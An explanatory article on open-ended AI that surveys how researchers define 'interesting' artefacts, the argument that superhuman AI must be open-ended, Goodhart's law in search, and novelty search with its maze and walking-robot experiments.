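# Open-ended AI and where its sense of what is interesting comes from

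## Endless discovery and the problem of choosing what to pursue

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing things that are new and meaningful to some observer, with no final goal. The idea comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers study life in general by building small worlds of evolving programs and creatures. They first called it "open-ended evolution", a phrase that *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces to work in the 1990s. The word "evolution" later became optional because the property need not be biological or even Darwinian, as Packard, Bedau and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019).

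Biological evolution is still the standard example of endless discovery. It started billions of years ago with something like a single cell and has since produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and the human brain. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) called the subject a grand challenge for science, alongside curing cancer and unifying physics, and complained that almost nobody had heard of it. They described all of nature as the output of a single run of a single algorithm that is still running. Programs that imitate evolution mostly run for a couple of days and then either settle on an answer or get stuck.

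Human culture is the other usual example. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 086 Ken Stanley* (2020), Stanley described human invention as a giant tree of discoveries with no particular destination, running from wheels and fire to computers and space stations. Other animals also have cultures that build up over time. A young leafcutter ant queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and after millions of years of this the fungus differs genetically from its wild relatives. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, propose that animal traditions accumulate for a while and then run into limits, while human culture keeps accumulating. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that this is because people can nest subgoals inside subgoals almost without limit,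 even in a task as simple as making breakfast. This is a hypothesis, and saying that human culture will never reach a limit is a strong claim about a process that is still under way.

### Why a fixed goal gets in the way

Most computer search works by optimisation. The programmer states a goal, and the program scores each candidate by how close it comes to that goal and discards the low scorers. This is the right approach for ordinary jobs, and Stanley says in the interview that anyone who wants a sandwich should make a sandwich. It works less well for ambitious goals, because the steps towards them tend to look nothing like the goals themselves. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a program that breeds simulated creatures for walking speed. If a creature develops a precursor to wings that doesn't make it walk any faster, the program discards it, and with it the chance of evolving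 flight from that precursor.

In this field, an artefact is anything an open-ended process produces, such as an image, a behaviour, a task, a theorem or a program. A stepping stone is an artefact that makes a later discovery reachable, often without resembling it. Vacuum tubes were stepping stones to the computer, though the people who first made them were not trying to build one. An optimiser is bad at keeping stepping stones. It often gets stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that is better than all its near neighbours but worse than some more distant ones. Cultural solutions can escape local optima when people find a new use for something they already have, according to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022).

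Stanley argues in the interview that survival and reproduction are a constraint on evolution rather than its goal, because the first organism had already managed both, and a goal is normally something one hasn't achieved at the start. Every later organism has to meet the same constraint, which ends some lineages without pointing the rest in any direction. This seems right about evolution as a whole, but less obviously right about particular stretches of it, in which animals do get faster and teeth do get sharper. Packard and colleagues report a distinction by Rasmussen and Sibani that handles these cases better. On their account, any open-ended evolution has two modes, optimisation and expansion, and expansion enlarges the space of things that could exist. For example, trees were one solution to staying alive, and they made giraffes possible, which no amount of improvement within a treeless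 world would have done.

### The loop

Systems meant to be open-ended share a loop. The system generates a variation on something it already has, judges the result, keeps or discards it, and builds on what it kept. Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory where visitors breed pictures, is one example. It displays a batch of variants of a picture, and the visitor clicks on the one she likes, which becomes the parent of the next batch. She can share a picture she is pleased with, and other visitors can continue from it. The stored pictures form an archive, which in general is the set of earlier artefacts that a system compares new ones against and continues its search from.

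The same loop can run inside a machine that learns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe two alternating phases. In one, the machine learns what it can from its present data and tasks. In the other, it uses what it has learned to produce new data and tasks, which it then learns from. They think that researchers understand the learning phase well and that the generating phase is the open problem. A language model that trains on its own unfiltered output gets worse, an effect called model collapse, so the machine needs a way to sort what it generates before learning from it.

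Generating new artefacts has become easy. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model trained on vast amounts of mostly human-made data and used for many different tasks. It can write a variation on nearly any artefact that can be expressed as text. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that programs now produce ideas, conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so the bottleneck is selecting among them.

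So an open-ended system's results depend heavily on the judging step and its criterion of interestingness, the rule for deciding what to keep and pursue and what to drop. Stanley illustrates this with a thought experiment in which organisms on Earth don't need to copy themselves, and anything that grows beyond a certain mass receives a child by divine intervention. Variation would go on exactly as before, but the world would fill up with inert blobs.

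The judgement also has to come early, so a usable criterion is partly a forecast. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out that researchers have to choose a direction before there is any objective to check the choice against. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a machine learner has to learn a task to measure how much it teaches, and that training on everything just to see what works is impractical.

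### New, learnable, worth having

"Interesting" is a hard word for an engineer to work with. Packard and colleagues used it in their list of the kinds of open-ended evolution and admitted that it made the entry "vague and subjective". The word is hard to pin down partly because it covers at least three properties. An artefact can be new, meaning that it differs from what came before. It can be learnable, meaning that studying it makes the learner better at predicting or doing something. Or it can be worth having, for its own sake or for what it leads to.

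Put a learning robot in a dining room with a television that shows only static and a drawer with ten different pieces of silverware. Even if the screen is a crude one, 100 dots by 100, each black or white, there are more than 10<sup>3000</sup> possible pictures, and the robot will never see the same one twice. If novelty is the criterion, the robot will sit in front of the television for ever. It will learn a single fact, that each dot is black half the time, and nothing after that. (Researchers know this as the noisy-TV problem.)

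Now suppose the robot's designers notice this and reward the robot for learning instead. The robot starts rearranging the silverware in the drawer. Ten pieces in a row can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the robot can master any of them with a little practice. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which is the source of the silverware example, raises the concern that an agent could get stuck forever on slightly new arrangements and never learn any other skill. The thousandth arrangement is technically new and learnable, but nobody would want a robot to spend its time on it.

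The silverware case has a fair reply. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the better learning-based measures share the idea that an object stops being interesting when there is nothing more to learn from it. A robot that had learned the general skill of laying things in a row would gain nothing from the thousandth arrangement and would move on. But whether it moves on in time depends on how well it generalises. A poor learner that needs a little fresh practice for every arrangement would go on making measurable progress for millions of them.

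Whether an artefact counts as new, learnable or interesting also depends on the observer, the person or system that encounters it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and instructive. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand every design but might not find any of them new. Worth varies in the same way. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's gears, which are a fine invention only if the world has hills and somebody cares about getting up them.

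Researchers disagree about whether worth needs to be a separate criterion. Hughes and colleagues leave it out of their formal definition, which requires only that artefacts be both novel and learnable to an observer. They account for worth through the observer's choice of which features are useful to learn about, but this leaves the problem unsolved, since someone still has to make that choice. Zhang and colleagues take interesting tasks to be, roughly, those that are worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and they doubt that anyone can define "worthwhile".

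Some researchers have tried to define "interesting" objectively. In their overview, Packard and colleagues describe an attempt by Bedau and others, who applied a pattern-finding algorithm to the stream of human patents and counted a new cluster of technology as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. This gives a definite number, but people had already done much of the judging, because a patent is something a person thought worth protecting. Without such a filter, a count of new things can be badly misleading. For example, the same overview describes a very simple system by Hintze that endlessly produces new entities that differ from one another but are statistically much the same.

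### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the standard reason for distrusting the obvious way to build a judge, which is to write a formula for interest and have the machine pursue high scores. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities.

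*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most here. The milder one needs only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. Height goes with skill at basketball, for example, but a coach who drafts players on height alone will get some tall people who can't play. The more severe one, extremal Goodhart, appears when hard optimisation leads to cases unlike any in which the measure and the goal went together. A measure that looks sound under light optimisation can then fail abruptly, with little warning, as the optimisation gets stronger.

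The damage from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, that is, on how often the gap is enormous. Intuitively, if a few candidates have greatly inflated scores, a search for the highest score will find them.

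As the dining room example showed, a search that maximises novelty finds static, and one that maximises learning can find endless silverware. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that hand-written formulas for interest keep producing such pathologies, for instance a crowd of solutions that differ on the surface and are all trivial. An open-ended search looks especially exposed to extremal failure, because it is supposed to leave familiar territory and keep going, while whoever wrote its formula checked it against artefacts that already existed.

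A measure can miss what people wanted from it even without any pressure. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics for detecting open-endedness in artificial worlds, and a world called Geb later passed the test at its highest level. Stanley and colleagues recall that few people were satisfied. Creatures in such worlds learned to chase each other or grow faster, but onlookers saw little else to get excited about.

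A good formula may still be possible, since Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength varies with the measure. The law also applies when a foundation model judges what is interesting. The model's rating is then the measure, and a long enough search may find artefacts that the model rates highly but no person finds interesting.

### People's taste, or a copy of it

It is an open question whether the criterion for what is interesting must come from people. Zhang and colleagues think that human intuition about what is interesting has driven civilisation's output, and that the formulas proposed so far capture it only imperfectly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber hold that a truly open-ended machine has to run its loop alone, with no person filtering the results, and that a machine may not learn most from the same things a human does. Evolution counts against the view that taste is indispensable,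 because it proceeded without anyone's taste to guide it.

The other dispute is about whether a foundation model that has learned from human data has its own sense of what is interesting or only a borrowed one. Zhang and colleagues say that these models already internalise human notions of interest, because people constantly write about what they find fascinating or dull. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that relying on these notions amounts to asking what a human would want to learn next. They say that current models have no special insight into what they themselves stand to learn, and that it is unclear how well they can tell a promising avenue from a dead end in a field where humans have not yet developed intuitions. Gangloff raises a related doubt about mathematics. When a model calls a theorem significant, its judgement may reflect the theorem itself or only a memory that the theorem became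 famous. These would be hard to tell apart for well-known results, but the difference should show on results that nobody has written about yet, which are the ones an open-ended system is meant to find.

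## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define superhuman intelligence as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. To make their argument, they needed a definition of open-endedness that didn't rely on the word "interesting", so they defined it in terms of prediction.

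### The definition

Imagine an observer who watches a system produce artefacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones. After seeing the first t artefacts, she predicts artefact number T. Her loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for the average over any randomness in the artefacts. The system is novel to her if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

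In words, freeze her knowledge at any moment and pick any future artefact, and a harder one will come after it. The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀T > t′ > t : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artefact stays the same, and seeing more of the history before she predicts it must always improve her prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if both conditions hold.

An endless textbook would satisfy these conditions. Suppose chapter 1 uses one idea, chapter 2 uses that idea plus a new one, and so on. A reader who has finished t chapters knows t ideas, and her loss on a later chapter T is the number of ideas in it that she doesn't know, T − t. After she reads chapter 1, chapters 3, 4 and 5 contain two, three and four unfamiliar ideas, so the book keeps getting harder. After she reads chapter 2, they contain one, two and three, so reading it helped.

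The table compares the textbook with three sources that fail, using invented losses.

| Source | Loss on artefacts 3, 4, 5 after seeing one | Loss on artefacts 3, 4, 5 after seeing two | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless textbook | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Static on a fixed screen | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Static on a growing screen | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Yes | No |
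| The same picture every time | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No | No |

Static on a fixed screen is the noisy television again. The viewer's predictions improve a little at first, but with what she knows at any given moment, tomorrow's static is exactly as hard to predict as next year's. If the screen gains a dot every day, the static does get harder to predict, but once she knows that each dot is black half the time, watching more of it doesn't help. With the repeating picture, her loss is zero and stays there.

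No finite run can prove that a system is open-ended, because the novelty condition requires that every artefact eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues therefore also describe systems as open-ended up to some time horizon. They admit that their learnability condition is strict, and suggest a looser version in which a longer history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

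### Which systems qualify

The argument's leading example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The artefacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Experts find them novel because they win with moves that a professional would rarely make. Experts can also learn from them, because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it, though later versions still beat them. But an oracle who knew the perfect strategy would never find anything new in such a program, and an average player would eventually stop being able to learn from it.

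Two other systems qualify as open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, keeps surprising human observers for about a month of training before the novelty levels off. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, will stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every terrain its software can represent.

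The definition of open-endedness isn't very hard to meet. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, argues that its method meets it too. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, had applied a stricter standard, judging that self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, had produced nothing like an open-ended explosion of complexity because the world around the players is fixed. No amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that writes poetry or does science. Hughes and colleagues agree that AlphaGo is narrow, so the disagreement is mostly about what "open-ended" should mean.

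The paper gives foundation models as an example of systems that are not open-ended. An observer who could model the fixed dataset behind a foundation model would eventually stop being surprised by its output, as with the static. Most people can't do that, so the model may look open-ended to them. The paper compares this to reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order. The reader would keep learning new things until her memory filled up and she reached the chain rule having forgotten what a derivative was. The paper also acknowledges that the dataset isn't really fixed, because developers retrain their models on new data, and that a model could combine ideas in new ways if something outside it checked the results.

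In the definition, the loss specifies which features matter to the observer. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers cares about the methods and not the font, so her loss counts only mistakes about methods. She must choose the loss before she knows the system. Otherwise, she could find any stack of papers open-ended by throwing it away and inventing her own line of research. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers because they want artefacts that people value. But they allow any observer, so that the definition also covers biological evolution and systems that might exceed human abilities.

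### Endless telephone numbers

The definition counts some trivial systems as open-ended. Suppose a system prints a list of random telephone numbers every day, and each list repeats the previous day's and adds one number. A reader with a perfect memory who has seen t lists knows t numbers. Her loss on list T is T − t, the count of numbers she can't know yet, which is the same as the loss for the textbook. Both inequalities hold forever, even though she learns nothing worth having.

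Hughes and colleagues could fairly reply that a sensible observer wouldn't score herself on telephone numbers, and that with a loss that ignored them the list would stop being novel at once. But then only the choice of loss distinguishes the textbook from the list. They do warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics, an open-ended system may in practice get lost in obscure theorems.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make a direct criticism: an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to count only useful information. Their setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward and gradually finds out what pays. For each level of expected reward ρ they define the bit-equivalent,

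B<sub>ρ</sub> = inf I(θ; A), taken over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

where θ is the unknown truth about the environment and I(θ; A) is the amount of information about it that the choice of action reflects. So the bit-equivalent is the least one would have to know to earn that much. An environment is open-ended if some agent can go on improving so that the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over time, grows in proportion to time.

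Telephone numbers add nothing to this measure unless knowing them helps the agent earn more reward. Some less trivial environments also fail. An agent playing ten slot machines never needs more than about 3.3 bits, enough to identify the best machine, however long it plays. An endless row of unrelated machines also fails, because the useful information grows at most logarithmically with time.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that one environment does qualify. It is an endless row of switches with hidden payoffs, about one in six of which is positive. On each turn, the agent chooses a finite set of switches to turn on. An agent that sticks to the first hundred switches can never use more than 100 bits. An agent that considers the whole row at once tries to turn on endlessly many untested switches, most of which have negative payoffs. An agent that widens its range at the right pace can keep learning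 useful things forever.

But an environment like this can still be dull. The switches are unrelated, and a person would soon tire of them. Zhu and Van Roy use the reward, rather than the observer's loss, to determine what is worth learning, but somebody has to supply the reward too. They note that their definition covers only bandits so far, and that their successful agent needs its designer to specify what it should try to learn at each stage.

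In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) count a discovery as interesting if it expands an agent's closure, meaning everything the agent could build from its basic operations and its rules for combining them. A new method of proof may expand the closure a lot, unlike a new telephone number. This criterion seems closer to what people mean by a fruitful idea. The closure's size alone can't be the measure, though, since the single operation "add one" generates infinitely many numbers.

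Other researchers object to fixing any measure in advance. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to specify beforehand what to look at, but open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody can fully anticipate. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) adopts a similar view from the artificial-life researchers Stepney and Hickinbotham, that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any predefined measure.

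Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham. They argue that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and that experimenters can then measure how well people predict a system's output. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes one way to remove the need for people, which is to use a vision-language model's internal representation of images in place of a human's.

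Fixing the observer makes the definition usable, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. An observer of early life whose loss covered only the chemistry of sea water would have missed the evolution of flight. It would have detected flight if its loss covered every detail, but then it would also have picked up uninteresting details such as telephone numbers.

### The argument in steps

The argument that Hughes and colleagues build on this definition runs roughly as follows.

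1. A superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. One of the things humans do is discover, and they do it open-endedly. Individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology through continual invention.
3. So a superhuman intelligence must be able to go on producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.
4. Training a foundation model on a fixed dataset doesn't give it this ability, and good human data may soon run out.
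5. Nobody is likely to assemble a dataset in advance that would teach it. People seldom record how ideas and inventions came about, and producing novelty for an observer means adapting to what she has already seen.
6. The system therefore has to gather its own data as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, testing them against evidence and building on the results.
7. Foundation models already know a lot about what people care about, so the fastest route is to combine them with open-ended algorithms.

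Steps 1 to 3 are about what superhuman AI would be, and steps 4 to 7 are about how to build it. Someone could accept either part and reject the other.

### What superhuman AI would be

Steps 1 to 3 come close to being true by definition. The conclusion follows if and only if the "wide range of tasks" includes making discoveries without end. A system could beat every human at every task on a long list, including proving any theorem people give it, yet never pose a question of its own. It would fit the definition of superhuman intelligence as worded, but any endless novelty in its output would come from the people asking the questions.

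The choice of observer is also a problem for the argument. A superhuman system might make discoveries that no human could follow, and so wouldn't be learnable to humans. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers, and write that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. But then a system could be superhuman without being open-ended for humans, the observers who matter most to Hughes and colleagues.

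The claim can be defended by letting the observer be anyone, including the AI itself, as the definition permits. But people then learn much less from it about what they would get. The claim is more useful as a standard for the kind of superhuman AI worth building, and the paper does say that any open-ended system people want to build should be able to help human observers keep up with it.

### How to build it

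Clune had already argued for building general AI with open-ended methods. He proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn by itself how to produce AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. He contrasted this with the usual approach, in which researchers invent components one at a time and assume that someone will eventually combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would have to learn the neural network's architecture, its learning rule, and the environments it trains in. Clune expected the environments to be the hardest part.

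Clune had two main reasons for optimism. First, computer vision researchers spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from around 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. He expected the same to happen to the design of AI itself. Second, evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind. This is good evidence that the approach can work given a planet and billions of years, but much weaker evidence that it would be the fastest approach on computers. Clune thought the AI-generating algorithm was more likely to succeed first, but said he was highly uncertain.

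Clune also distinguished AI-generating algorithms from open-ended ones. An algorithm with the goal of passing the Turing test could stop once it produced an AI that passed, while one that kept inventing new music forever would be open-ended but might never produce general AI. He still favoured open-ended search, because testing directly for an ambitious goal can provide no useful signal. For example, IQ tests would not help someone breed intelligence from bacteria, since every bacterium would fail.

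An open-ended search still needs a rule for which environments to keep. Clune's most promising candidate was to keep an environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard for agents from earlier environments and they learn it faster than beginners do. The growing telephone list might pass even this test, because an agent that knows yesterday's list has less to learn of today's. Clune left open the major question of how to restrict the search to environments that people find interesting.

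The hand-designed approach has done better so far. The major advances since 2019 have come from foundation models. People largely designed their architectures and training methods, and most of their knowledge came from human data. This is consistent with Clune's argument, because he expected hand-designed systems to lead in the near to middle term.

Hughes and colleagues made a riskier prediction, that the gains from scaling up foundation models' training on passive data alone would soon plateau. This is hard to test now because many developers added reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal-level result in the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

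AI models have become much better at mathematics problems that people set for them. This is evidence against the strong claim that a system has to choose its own problems before it can become superhuman at anything. It is much weaker evidence against Hughes and colleagues' version of steps 4 to 7. A system like AlphaProof generates its own data, as step 6 requires, and if successive versions of AlphaGo are open-ended, successive versions of an improving theorem prover may be too.

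The drawback of this defence is that a definition covering so many learning systems makes the claim hard to refute. The clearest counterexample would be a model that was trained once on a fixed body of human data and then kept making discoveries for years without learning from any of them. Even a perfect score on set problems would show little about whether a system could find problems worth solving, because a person chose each problem and a check determined when it was solved.

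### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton reach a conclusion much like step 6 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating humans can't on its own produce superhuman ability in many important fields, that useful human data is running out, and that agents will have to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Human data also contains human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

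Their essay is a forecast, and most of the successes that support it are in games, simulations and formal mathematics, where the reward is clear. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never extended to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They think it now can, because agents can act on computers and in the real world, where there is plenty to measure.

But the open-endedness Silver and Sutton ask for allows a final goal. Their agents maximise rewards that come from measurements, such as exam results for a language tutor or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. They even mention that pursuing a single reward well enough in a rich environment might produce broad intelligence, because the agent would need so many skills to do it. Clune, by contrast, argues for open-ended search because he expects an ambitious goal to mislead the search.

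Silver and Sutton have a partial answer to this. An agent that optimizes for long-term reward can take steps that look useless or harmful at first, and the reward can change. If a user asks to get fitter, the system might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then adjust the mixture when she is dissatisfied. This should help when the designers chose the wrong measurement, but less so with a stepping stone whose value nobody can anticipate.

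Silver and Sutton also disagree with Hughes and colleagues about human judgement. Hughes and colleagues suggest using a foundation model inside the system as a proxy observer, to steer the search towards what people would find novel and interesting. Silver and Sutton believe that judging an agent's actions in advance usually limits how well it can perform, because the agent can't discover strategies that its human raters undervalue.

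They do not object to human reactions as such. A person who reports that a cake tasted good gives the agent evidence about the world, while an expert who rates the recipe before anyone has baked it gives only an opinion. The equivalent for a system that makes discoveries would be to reward it for how people later used each theorem or invention. Some of those uses might take decades to appear, but the system would have to decide what to keep long before then.

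## Novelty as the criterion: novelty search and its successors

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, so it doesn't have to predict which will be useful. It ignores any goal its designers have. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the algorithm, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it at greater length. The idea came partly from Picbreeder. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley) cites both Picbreeder and novelty search as reasons to ask whether setting a goal in advance has hidden drawbacks.

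### Deception

A goal-based score is deceptive when following it leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart seems like the direct way to free them, but it tightens the tube. To escape, a person must first push them together, which looks like getting more stuck. A program that rewarded each move for pulling the fingers further apart would never find this solution.

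Researchers had tried to get around deception before, for example by keeping the population varied or by training on a series of easier tasks. But candidates in a varied population are still selected by how well they score on the goal. And to lay out the right series of easier tasks, a designer must already know the stepping stones, which is unlikely for an ambitious goal.

### How novelty search works

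Novelty search needs a behaviour description, the list of measurements by which it decides how different two candidates are. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops when its time runs out. The search then works roughly like this:

1. Create a population of robots, each controlled by a small neural network.
2. Run each robot in the maze and record where it stops.
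3. Give each robot a novelty score, which is high if few other robots have stopped nearby.
4. Store the most novel robots in a permanent archive.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, making small random changes to their networks, and return to step 2.

The novelty score of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(x, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(x, μ<sub>k</sub>)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub> are the k robots, in the current population or the archive, that stopped closest to x. In other words, it is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and a population of 250.

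Here is an invented example with four robots and k = 2. The goal is at (10, 10), and a dead end lies just below it, behind a wall. Robots A, B and C have driven into the dead end, while D has gone to a different part of the maze.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to the goal | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 8) | 2.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | (10, 7) | 3.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |
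| C | (10, 6) | 4.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.5 |
| D | (2, 2) | 11.3 | 8.9 and 9.4 | 9.2 |

A goal-based search would breed from A, which is stuck behind the wall. Novelty search would breed from D, although the score doesn't measure whether D is on the right route. D's advantage is temporary. If two of its offspring stop at (2, 1) and (2, 3), D's score falls to 1, and the search rewards robots that end up somewhere else.

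The archive stops the search from cycling through the same places, because a place that robots visited long ago still counts as visited. A robot enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3, only D would enter. The program raises the threshold when too many robots get in and lowers it when none do.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is faster than trying everything. First, many different networks drive a robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Second, their method, NEAT, starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the robots have run into every nearby wall, the only way to do something new is to avoid the walls. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the same could work for a beginner at checkers facing a champion, who could try to lose in new ways until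 there were none left.

### The maze and the walking robot

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. It had 400 time steps to get through one of two mazes, both with dead ends that led close to the goal. In the harder maze, the robot first had to go a long way in what looked like the wrong direction.

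Lehman and Stanley ran the same program with the same settings under three rules for choosing parents: novelty, closeness to the goal, and chance. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

| | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze: average robots tested before success | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze: runs that succeeded | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

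In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random. The novelty search runs that succeeded needed 35,109 robots on average.

The second experiment used a simulated robot with two legs and no torso, which could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal-based search rewarded the distance the robot covered in 15 simulated seconds. Novelty search rewarded new patterns of movement, recorded as the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second, so falling over in a new way counted as much as walking well.

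Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for the goal-based search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the goal-based search travelled 6.8. More than 40 per cent of the goal-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

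The maze results are dramatic, but Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive. The results show that pursuing a goal can fail badly, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Walking is a fairer test because nobody designed the task to be deceptive, and there novelty search had a smaller advantage and the results varied a lot from run to run. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. They also report that Mouret repeated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, so it doesn't seem to depend on NEAT.

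### Where it fails

Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 runs out of 100 and goal-based search in 2, which was not a significant difference. A robot that wandered to a new patch of ground counted as novel, even though it had learned nothing about getting around walls.

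The number of possible behaviours alone doesn't seem to be the problem. In another test, in the enclosed maze, the behaviour description recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, giving 400 numbers instead of 2. There are far more possible routes than stopping places, yet novelty search solved the maze about as quickly as before. Lehman and Stanley think this is because a small network can't easily produce a chaotic route, so the search finds the more orderly ones first.

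Together, the two tests suggest that a large space of behaviours does little harm if the easy ways of being different run out. They never run out in the open field, because a robot can always stop a bit further away. So novelty search needs something to limit easy variation, such as walls or the laws of physics. Lehman and Stanley expect it to struggle at tasks such as classifying patterns, which have no such natural limits. They suggest adding a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail requirement that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts.

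Walls only postpone the problem of trivial variation, though. Even in the enclosed maze, the search could continue long after a robot reached the goal, breeding robots that stop in slightly different places. This is the same problem as the robot with its endless arrangements of silverware. Lehman and Stanley admit that a person would find such variation underwhelming, and that growing complexity is not interesting in itself.

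Another weakness is that novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution. If one robot has reached the goal, a second robot that gets there faster is not counted as novel, because it stops in the same place. Mouret found that novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while combining novelty with closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search tries to fix both weaknesses by looking for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. In an early version, novelty search with local competition, a candidate earns credit for being novel and outperforming the candidates that behave most like it. For example, a heavy, slow simulated creature competes with other heavy creatures and doesn't have to outrun a light one.

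MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm from 2015, does this with a grid. Suppose an engineer wants walking robots of many shapes and chooses height and mass as the behaviour description. The program divides the ranges of height and mass into intervals, forming a grid of cells that each hold at most one robot. It then repeats the four steps described in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023). It picks a robot from the grid at random, alters it, measures the new robot's height, mass and speed, and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The usual measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the best quality found in each cell.

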